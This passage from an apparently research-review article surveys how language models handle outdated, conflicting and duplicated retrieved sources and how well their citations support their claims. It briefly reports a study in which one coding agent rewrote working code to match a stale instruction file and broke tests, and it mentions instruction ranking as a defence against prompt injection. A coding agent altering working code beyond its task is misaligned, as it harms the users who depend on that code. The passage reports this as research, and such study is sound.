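A model may still use a document that it recognises as outdated. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues asked two small models to label each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated documents superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the outdated documents uncertain. When told to follow documents they had labelled superseded or uncertain, the models often gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without documents. Llama got 35 of 53 such questions wrong, and Qwen got 36 of 49 wrong. The labels and answers came from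 separate prompts, so the models could not see their labels when they answered.

Coding agents are a clearer example. Many software projects contain an instruction file that an agent reads before it starts work, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex CLI. Developers often change the code without updating this file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company code repositories, in which 73.8% of such files had never changed after their first version.

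Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which a file of instructions for programmers specified one convention and the existing code used another. In one project, the instructions were to report messages with the `print` function, but every module used a logging system. They then had Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, add a feature to each project, and gave the same tasks to Codex CLI, running on GPT-6 Sol. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

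Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Its user would still have had a warning, which the agents in the study by Yang and colleagues rarely gave. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in 2 of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it changed working code to fit the file, and 17 of those runs broke tests that the project had passed before.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the agents receive the two sources. The software presents the file as an instruction and the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hidden text in a web page cannot take control of an agent. As a result, an outdated description of the code ranks above the code itself.

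The remedy was one sentence in the user's instruction file directing the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and code disagreed, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code, both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run, and neither rewrote existing code. The share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

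Like stating the end of validity, the sentence works because it gives the agent a rule for choosing between the sources, but it does not help the agent identify which one is outdated. In all 40 projects, the file was outdated by design, but an agent could not have distinguished it from a file containing a new rule that the team had not yet applied to its old code. There, the same sentence would preserve the old convention. Xu and Wu did not test this case, so the sentence is safest in projects where the code is known to be ahead of the documentation.

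### Ranking documents by date

Another option is to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a step that re-sorts search results, which gives each document a score:

score = ½ · (similarity + recency) + 0.1 · bonus

Similarity measures how close the document's meaning is to the question's. Recency is the document's year, scaled so the oldest document in the collection gets 0 and the newest gets 1. The bonus is 1 if the text contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance and 0 otherwise.

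In a collection that runs from 2014 to 2024, revision B from 2018 has a recency of 0.4 and revision C from 2024 has a recency of 1. If their similarities to the question are 0.82 and 0.80, an ordinary search ranks revision B first. Without the bonus for replacement language, the re-ranker scores revision B at 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.61 and revision C at 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90, so revision C ranks first.

The test collection held one current and two outdated documents for each question. When the dates were correct, re-ranking lowered the poisoning rate in all four comparisons.

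| Subject and model | Ordinary search | Re-ranked by date | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% | 10.0 |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% | 9.0 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% | 4.6 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% | 9.2 |

The reduction for Qwen2.5-7B in medicine could be due to chance. More than half of the answers were still wrong, which matters more than the reductions. Since models nearly always follow a current document when given one, the re-ranker must often have supplied an outdated one, possibly because the formula scales years over the whole collection, so a gap of a year or two between versions adds little to the score.

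In an earlier, idealised test, a simple recency rule with correct dates reduced poisoned answers to zero, from 16 of 66 for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for Claude. But both the rule and the re-ranker need reliable dates. Without dates, the re-ranker made no significant difference, and with incorrect dates it never selected the current document.

Language models used to re-rank search results may favour newer documents. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to search results and had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, re-rank them. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list, and one passage shifted by 95 places. The average shift was much smaller, about two places for GPT-4o.

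Dates had a strong effect here and in the study by Oh and colleagues, but little effect in the fixed-document experiment. This is probably because the models in the first two studies could compare the dates of competing texts, while those in the fixed-document experiment saw only one document.

### When the newest document is the wrong one

A rule to prefer the newest document would have given the operator the right limit, but it fails when a newer document changes only part of an older one. Suppose the pump's manufacturer issues an amendment in 2025 that changes only the grade of oil. Revision C is still in force and is still the only source for the temperature limit. In a collection that now runs from 2014 to 2025, the re-ranker would put the amendment above revision C unless revision C's similarity to the question was at least 0.09 higher. Deleting every older document would remove the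 limit from the collection altogether.

Partial changes are normal in technical documentation, and Internet standards are one example. The index of these standards, known as RFCs, uses "Obsoletes" for a document that replaces an older one and "Updates" for one that amends it and leaves it in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used 48 replacements and 48 updates from this index to test LLM judges that check whether a cited document is in force. It is hard to tell a replacement from an update by title, because in both cases the older and newer documents often have nearly identical titles. A system can tell them apart using the publisher's record if it stores that record with the documents.

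A model given both the old and the new guidance may still combine them badly. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models a former medical recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. A response could fall short, for example, by omitting a condition on who should receive a treatment or by stating the recommendation too strongly. Many of these responses were still clinically acceptable, since 91.6% of the model's answers counted as correct. Instructing Qwen3-4B to prioritise the revised evidence reduced the share of responses that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% but did not significantly increase full incorporation.

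The rule also fails when a question concerns the past. If an investigator asks whether the pump exceeded its limit during a failure in 2021, the right source is revision B, not revision C. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built a test of German law around such questions in *Asking For An Old Friend*. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver on 3 March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The current law, which permits this, took effect on 24 August 2017, so the order was unlawful. In another, an auditor's mistake in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, although the present cap of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

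Prior and colleagues compared web search with a system that read the date of the events from the question and searched only the statutes in force on that date. The table shows how often each model reached the right legal conclusion on 113 questions that required one older provision. The ranges cover two versions of the date-filtered search.

| Model | No documents | Web search | Search filtered by date |
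|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8–81.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 44.3–50.4% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can often answer correctly by luck. The filtered system also searched a curated collection of statutes, which gave it an advantage over web search apart from the date filter. Prior and colleagues checked whether the filter itself helped by removing it on some of the questions, and accuracy dropped substantially. Web search did worse on questions about events before late 2014 than on later ones, which suggests that it tended to return recent law.

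A date filter must still use the right date, and a legal case may contain several. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, using Chinese court judgments issued after the Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. A dispute that reaches court in 2023 may concern a guarantee signed in 2016, which the older law generally governs. The researchers gave nine models the facts and claims of each case, without any statutes, and asked which provisions applied. All nine scored above 70% when the new code governed the case and below 25% when the older law did. Most errors came from applying the new code to cases governed by the older law.

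The models applied the new code by default, but not for lack of legal knowledge. They recognised which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time and correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the rules for old cases. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied retroactively raised GPT-5.4's score on old cases from 23.7% to 41.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 14% to nearly 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from about 2% to about 11%. Even with the reminder, a lawyer would have to check which date governs the case before relying on a search filtered by that date.

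## What happens when the sources contradict one another?

Documents can disagree even when none is out of date. The pump manual's limit of 85 °C and the vendor bulletin's limit of 80 °C are both in force, so filtering by date cannot resolve the conflict. Whether the system should give one limit, give both, or explain why they differ depends on why the documents disagree.

### Five ways for sources to relate

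*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five relations between retrieved documents and defines the response each calls for. The last column applies them to the pump.

| Relation | Response it calls for | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | A direct answer, without added doubt | Revision C and a wall chart both give 85 °C |
| Complementary information | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate | The bulletin's 80 °C applies only to pumps with one type of bearing |
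| Conflicting opinions or findings | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally | Manufacturer and vendor tested the same bearing and recommend different limits |
| Outdated information | Give the current answer, and optionally mention the older one | Revision B gives 95 °C and revision C gives 85 °C |
| Misinformation | Disregard the wrong source and answer from reliable ones | A typing error in a checklist turns 85 °C into 185 °C |

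Cattan and colleagues distinguish complementary information from a real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once. An engineer can accept a limit of 85 °C for one bearing and 80 °C for another, but not both limits for the same bearing.

Short passages often leave out the context needed to tell whether sources really contradict one another. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?", Google's extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history, such as the first release of a car. A system that finds two different limits for a pump should therefore read the surrounding pages before it reports a conflict.

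If the conflict is real, a neutral summary still leaves the operator to decide what to do. Here the system can report the disagreement and recommend shutting down at 80 °C until an engineer settles the question, because that respects both limits. Many medical conflicts have no such safe option, since both giving and withholding a treatment can do harm.

### Naming the type first

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions and retrieved an average of 9.2 web pages for each. Two annotators labelled every case independently and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. The annotators found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions or findings in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in five. The questions came from sets known to produce conflicts, so these counts do not show how common each type is in ordinary searches.

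The researchers tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking. An LLM judge, which matched human judgments on 89% of 100 examples, decided whether each response took the form that its conflict type calls for. With a plain prompt, an average of 64.5% of responses did. Asking the model to identify the conflict type in a separate step before answering raised the average to 73.5%, and asking for the type and the answer together raised it to 71.2%. Giving the model the annotators' label for the conflict type raised it to 88.7%.

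The models identified the correct type in only 53% to 65% of cases, and these errors account for much of the remaining gap. The effect also depended heavily on the type, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking show.

| Conflict type | Plain prompt | Type identified first | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
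| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

Nearly all the improvement was on conflicting opinions and findings. With the plain prompt, the model tended to give only one side or strongly favour one. The extra step gave slightly worse results where the sources agreed, since a model that looks for conflict may express unjustified doubt.

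An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of this, because on questions with a single correct answer, the models included that answer 86% to 94% of the time, whichever prompt they received. They erred in how they presented the other answers. For example, if a response gives the correct limit of 85 °C and then offers 95 °C as another view, an operator could still choose the wrong one.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that detects and then resolves conflicts. The system scored 5.3 to 6.1 points higher than the alternatives on three benchmarks. Removing its annotations from the answers lowered their correctness scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points, so part of the gain may reflect the LLM judge's bias toward structured output.

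A prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs the model to assess each document, then name the type of conflict and plan its answer. The model must not abstain merely because the documents disagree. This rule is useful because an operator learns more from two conflicting limits, each with its source, than from a statement that the evidence is insufficient.

### Contradictions that are hard to see

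A model must notice a conflict before it can classify it. *WikiContradict*, a 2024 benchmark, gave five models pairs of contradictory passages from Wikipedia. All of them struggled to reflect the contradiction in their answers, especially when finding it took reasoning. Lee, Kangmin and Kim (2025), in *MAGIC*, found the same weakness with conflicts that span several facts. The models they tested often failed to locate the exact contradiction even when they detected one.

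Technical documents can easily contain conflicts that appear only when several facts are combined. Suppose the pump manual allows a bearing temperature of 85 °C, and a separate data sheet states that the recommended grease breaks down at 80 °C. The data sheet gives no shutdown limit, so comparing the limits in the two documents would not reveal the conflict. To find it, the model has to connect the pump to its bearing, the bearing to its grease, and the grease to the temperature at which it breaks down.

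Conflicts are also common in searches on real questions. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, built a benchmark called ConfRAG from 1,814 questions, each with an average of 9.58 paragraphs from the web. For 57.2% of the questions, the paragraphs explicitly contradicted one another. The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Answer clustering:** sorting the paragraphs by the answer they support.
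- **Answer coverage:** including the different answers in the response.
- **Reason coverage:** including the reasons behind those answers.

Yuan and colleagues report substantial gaps in performance even for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The third task matters most for decision support because the reasons can show whether two limits apply to different bearings. Business documents are no easier, since every model Miao and colleagues tested missed more than half of the conflicts.

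The effect of a contradiction can also depend on the form of the evidence. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) combined text with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Qwen3-8B scored 86.0 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer when the two sources agreed. When they conflicted, its score fell to 21.9 or 76.2, depending on which source contained the conflicting evidence. A plant that keeps its limits in both a database and a set of manuals should therefore test conflicting evidence in each.

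### One reader per document

When a model reads all the documents in one prompt, it can overlook a rare answer in favor of a common one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents MADAM-RAG, a method intended to prevent this by having a separate agent read each document.

Suppose a user asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name, and a third wrongly gives 1998. Each document is assigned to a separate language-model agent, which answers from that document alone. Another model, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The agents read this and either keep or revise their own answers. This debate ends after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer. Ideally, the final answer gives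 1963 and 1956, explains that they belong to different people, and leaves out 1998.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. On average, a question has 2.2 correct answers and comes with 5.5 documents, of which 1.7 are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no false one. They also used FaithEval, an existing benchmark in which the evidence conflicts but each question has one correct answer.

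| Model | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

The debate helped much more when there was only one correct answer. On RAMDocs, where a system has to keep some disagreements and reject others, at least about two thirds of the responses were still wrong. The method also needs many more model calls. With 5.5 documents and three rounds, it makes about 17 calls to the agents and three to the aggregator, while the ordinary prompt takes one call.

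Reading documents separately does not remove the influence of how many support each answer either. When Wang and colleagues added between one and three false documents to questions with two correct answers, the single prompt's score fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG still scored higher, but its score also fell as they added more false documents.

The method depends on each agent reading its document correctly. In *X-MADAM-RAG*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) tested a variant on 300 questions with Chinese and English evidence. One agent per document extracted a candidate answer, and fixed rules grouped the candidates and reported any conflict. Using Qwen2.5-7B, the system got 96.7% of the questions right, compared with 87.0% for a single prompt. But a simple program that looked for phrases such as "the answer is" got 100% without using a language model.

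Kang and colleagues then rewrote the documents to remove those phrases and retested 100 of the questions. The simple program got none right, the system with separate agents got 30%, and the single prompt got 65%. When the researchers supplied the correct candidate for each document, the same grouping rules produced a perfect score. The errors therefore came from reading individual documents, before they were compared.

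This result comes from one small model and a pipeline without the debate Wang and colleagues used, so it does not show that their method has the same weakness. But it suggests testing the reading step separately, with documents worded as they are in the real collection.

### Four copies of one notice

Suppose the pump's manufacturer once issued a notice with a limit of 95 °C, and staff copied the figure into a training handout, a shift checklist, a wiki page and an FAQ. The manufacturer has since withdrawn that notice and issued another with a limit of 85 °C. A search returns the four copies and the current notice, and a majority vote gives 95 °C by four to one.

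Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with the vote. Assume that 95 °C and 85 °C are the only possible answers and start out equally likely, and that each document is right 80% of the time. If all five documents were independent, the odds would be

95 °C : 85 °C = 0.8⁴ × 0.2 : 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 64 : 1

which makes 95 °C about 98% likely. But if the original notice is wrong, all four copies are wrong with it, so together they count as one document:

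95 °C : 85 °C = 0.8 × 0.2 : 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 : 1

Once the system has information that the manufacturer withdrew the original notice, the copies are not evidence of today's limit. That leaves only the current notice, which gives odds of 4 to 1 for 85 °C. The same five pages therefore give a 98%, 50% or 20% probability of 95 °C, depending on what information the system has about their origin.

That knowledge is easy to lose. A "withdrawn" label on the original notice does not appear on existing copies. Ranking by date could make matters worse, because a checklist typed last month has a newer date than the current notice. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026), a paper on memory shared by several AI agents, calls this kind of problem a "false majority".

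Real sources often lie between full independence and exact copying. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for measurements whose errors follow a normal distribution. If k sources have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Four sources are worth four if ρ = 0, 1.6 if ρ = 0.5, and only one if ρ = 1.

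Repetition sways language models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that listed different values for the same fact about a fictional person, company or other entity, and had the models choose between the values. Most models preferred values from a government agency or newspaper to those from a private person or social media user. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 switched to the user's value. The repetition shifted the models' preference by an average of 30 percentage points, although it added no new source.

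When Schuster and colleagues instead named two different users above a single table, the models' preferences shifted by only about 6 points and still favored the government agency. A sound method would instead respond more to a second user than to a second copy of the same user's table, because the second user might be another witness. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition but usually did not restore their original preferences. Further training of Gemma 3 4B, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79.2%. The models had to choose without writing out any reasoning, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier.

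Newer models can weigh repeated evidence well if they know how the reports depend on one another. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on artificial cases in which two sources each gave three reports. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each answer. They then instructed the models to count each source only once.

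When the three reports erred independently, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability without the instruction. With it, they followed the rule in all 744 cases, which meant discarding useful evidence, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were exact copies. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 independent cases, yet its answers improved slightly.

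"Count each source once" is therefore good advice for the four pump pages but bad advice for four engineers who each measured the bearing. A model needs a record of where each page came from, which ordinary documents seldom provide. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents. Three agents that share a model family or a document collection may supply much less independent information than the number of messages implies. The problem also arises when each agent reads only one document, because four copies of a notice produce four matching answers.

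### Two guidelines and one trial

ME/CFS, or myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome, is a long-term illness in which exertion can make symptoms worse. Sources on its treatment conflict in several ways. In 2007, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) supported graded exercise therapy, which increases activity in fixed steps. NICE's 2021 guideline reversed this and rejected cognitive behavioural therapy as a primary treatment. A 2023 report by IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, found a short-term benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy.

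The older of the two NICE guidelines is outdated, so a system should follow the one from 2021. NICE and IQWiG reached conflicting findings, so a system should present both. A system that preferred the newest document would choose IQWiG merely because its report came later. Counting sources would not help either, because both bodies assessed the same study, the PACE trial, and reached different conclusions about it.

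*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system for this illness built around a hand-written register of known conflicts. The register covers four subjects: graded exercise therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy, diagnostic criteria and the name of the disease. For each subject, it lists phrases that might appear in a question and each guideline's position. If a question contains one of the phrases and the retrieved guidelines take different positions, the software instructs the model to present both sides with their sources. The model therefore does not have to detect the conflict itself, and a clinical specialist can update the register by editing a text file.

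When a question matches none of the register's phrases, the software ranks passages about known conflicts lower to avoid raising them unnecessarily. This is a serious weakness, because unusual wording could make the system less likely than an ordinary search to reveal a disagreement. Chen reports no false alarms on unrelated questions, but a missed conflict is more dangerous for a patient than a false alarm.

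Chen compared ARCagent with Grok-4.20, the model it runs on, and with a version of ARCagent without the adjusted ranking. The benchmark has 1,200 questions, and the LLM judge was Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure | Grok-4.20 without documents | Simpler retrieval | ARCagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, LLM judge | 91.1% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Questions about conflicts, LLM judge | 87.6% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
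| Human raters | 94.1% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

The judge scored ARCagent 4.2 points higher than Grok-4.20, but the human raters scored it half a point lower. The raters were three medical graduate students who scored 50 question-answer pairs, too few to show that either system is better, so the overall gain is not established. Chen defends the judge by noting that its average over all the systems was within 0.2 points of the human average. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in such an average, and here the judge scored ARCagent 1.7 points higher than the humans did and Grok-4.20 lower by 3.0 points.

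The human scores do not separate questions about conflicts from the rest, so ARCagent may still do better on them. Chen's main example does not settle this. In the text of the paper, Chen writes that Grok-4.20 treated graded exercise therapy as an established approach, but the Grok-4.20 answer quoted in a table correctly reports that NICE advises against it. That answer does omit IQWiG's position, which ARCagent included.

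### The mix of evidence and the wording of the question

When sources disagree, the search may return only one side. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this changes a model's answers to health questions. It uses 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labelled web pages "helpful" if they agreed with the medical consensus and "harmful" if they contradicted it.

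The researchers also varied the wording of the questions, so that some presupposed the correct answer, some were neutral, and some presupposed the wrong one. For example, a user might begin with "My doctor told me that" a treatment works, or express disbelief and ask the model to agree. The table shows how often the answers took the correct side on the 27 general health questions.

| Question presupposes | GPT-4.1, no document | GPT-4.1, helpful | GPT-4.1, harmful | GPT-5, no document | GPT-5, helpful | GPT-5, harmful |
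|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 92.5% | 97.4% | 50.9% | 85.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% |
| Nothing | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| The wrong answer | 66.7% | 93.0% | 32.6% | 66.7% | 98.7% | 36.5% |

One harmful page cut GPT-5's accuracy on neutral questions by almost half, while one helpful page brought it close to 100%. The four other models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, showed the same pattern. On the COVID-19 questions, a harmful page lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86.3% to 80.2%. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained models more carefully against false claims about the pandemic. If so, a system that resists well-known falsehoods could still accept an error about an obscure treatment or a pump.

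Deliberately misleading documents reduced accuracy more than ordinary harmful pages did. With the most effective kind, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 answered less than 5% of neutral general health questions correctly. Adding one helpful page restored some of the lost accuracy. On questions that presupposed the correct answer, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 1.7% to between 39% and 45%, and the order of the two documents made little difference.

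The balance of evidence mattered more. When GPT-4.1 received eight helpful passages and two harmful or misleading ones, its accuracy was usually above 90%. With the proportions reversed, accuracy ranged from zero to about 94%, depending on the type of document, the subject and the wording of the question. The larger group always came first in the prompt, so this test does not fully separate the effect of number from the effect of position. Even so, a search that returns eight pages from one side can determine the model's answer.

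The wording of the question mattered most when the model had no helpful page. Without documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 26 points lower when the question presupposed the wrong answer than when it presupposed the right one, although each of the two accuracies is based on only 27 answers. With a helpful page, the gap was about four points. An operator who asks "95 °C is still fine, isn't it?" may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks for the limit, especially if the search misses the current manual.

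Amirshahi and colleagues describe the effect of wording as consistent across models and conditions, but their results include exceptions. On COVID-19 questions with a helpful page, GPT-5 was right 86.0% of the time when the question presupposed the correct answer and 95.8% when it presupposed the wrong one. Neutral wording is sensible, but it does little to counter a harmful page, which more than halved GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions.

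## Do the explanation and its citations show the reader that something is wrong?

The reader of an answer usually cannot inspect the search, so the explanation may be the only sign of a fault. Suppose the system tells the pump operator to shut down at 85 °C and wait 30 minutes before restarting. It attaches a quote from revision C: "Bearing temperature must not exceed 85 °C." Four questions apply to this explanation:

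- **Coverage:** does each claim have a citation?
- **Quotation:** does the quoted text appear in the cited document?
- **Support:** does the quote back the whole claim?
- **Reliance:** did the model use the cited passage to produce the answer?

The explanation passes on coverage and quotation but fails on support, because the quote contains nothing about 30 minutes. A reader can't judge reliance from the text, since a model that had learned the 85 °C limit in training could produce the same sentence and quote.

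A fluent explanation easily passes on coverage and quotation because the model only has to put a marker after each sentence and copy text from its input. Ordinary software can check both by matching text. To check support, someone has to compare the claim with the quote detail by detail. Reliance can't be checked from the finished text because it depends on how the model arrived at the answer.

### Fourteen models and four guidelines

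Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured coverage, quotation and support separately in 14 models. They used four US guidelines on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the matter with a patient.

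DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected the relevant guideline sections once, and all 14 models received the same selection, so the search could not favour any of them. The prompt asked for two or three sentences, with a short word-for-word quote after each claim. The researchers then put every answer through four stages:

1. Software split the answer into sentences, and a language model picked out those that made a checkable clinical claim.
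2. A claim counted as covered if a citation followed it, with no other claim in between.
3. The software checked whether at least one of the claim's quotes appeared in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and for omissions marked with an ellipsis.
4. An LLM judge received only the question, the claim and its genuine quotes, and decided whether the quotes supported every point of the claim.

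All figures in the table are percentages of the model's claims.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quote | Quotes support whole claim | Same, after a search for better quotes | Quotes support whole claim, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
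| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 66.8 | 90.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 | 46.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 81.6 | 47.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
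| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

Even the four best models fully supported only 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 is the clearest example of how a model can quote accurately without fully supporting its claims. All 1,065 of its quotes were genuine, and 98.0% of its claims had at least one, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Of the 645 claims with a genuine quote, 399 had partial support, two had none, and the judge found no contradictions.

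In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so a clinician could not tell from it whether that detail came from the guideline. Most shortfalls were like this one, where the model added something the quote did not support. In 40 claims, though, the model overstated the strength of the evidence or recommendation, and in nine it applied the guidance to too broad a group. Those errors are probably more dangerous, because the quote appears to support the claim unless the reader compares the wording closely.

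The missing evidence was usually in the sections that the models had received. DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched each model's sections for passages that supplied the unsupported details. Adding these passages raised the share of fully supported claims for Claude Opus 5 from 37.1% to 85.1%. The retrieved text supported most of its claims, but the reader could not see this from its quotes. The 85.1% may be somewhat too high, because the software checked only that each passage existed, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether it filled the gap.

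The three weakest models failed earlier. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes were genuine, and GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. Simple software can flag an invented quote or a missing citation, but it would flag almost nothing in Claude Opus 5's answers.

### How firm is the 37.1%?

The scoring is all-or-nothing, so it lowers the scores of models that put many details in one sentence. If a model's quotes had an independent 80% chance of supporting each detail, they would fully support a one-detail claim 80% of the time and a four-detail claim about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). About half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims were at least 35 words long, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But length does not explain the whole gap, because among claims shorter than 25 words, Claude Opus 5 fully supported 59.3% and GPT-5.4 81.0%.

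The prompt also contributed, because it asked for a short quote. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quote that supported every point of the claim, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 54.0%. Two repeat runs with the original prompt gave 43.4% and 43.2%, so the headline figure is at the low end of the normal variation between runs.

The LLM judge seems reliable, if slightly strict. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims themselves and agreed with it on 91% and 89%. In every disagreement, the judge gave the harsher verdict. Two other LLM judges also placed GPT-5.4 far ahead of Claude Opus 5. The gap between genuine quotes and full support is therefore well established for these models, but its size depends on the prompt and the scoring. The 14 models do not include the strongest ones available in December 2026.

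### Links to the web

The models in that study only had to quote text they had already received, and citing web pages leaves more room for error. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, which tests such citations. It splits a medical answer into single statements, downloads the cited pages and has a language model check whether any of them supports each statement. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, half or more of the responses tested were not fully supported.

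The team's preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), gives detailed results for five models that are now old. When models had no web access, only 40% to 70% of their links led to a valid page. Web search largely solved the problem of nonexistent sources, and GPT-4 with web search did not invent links. However, the pages it cited did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

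The test also counted a statement as supported if any page cited in the response backed it, even one cited for something else. A reader who followed only the nearest link could have found less support than these figures suggest.

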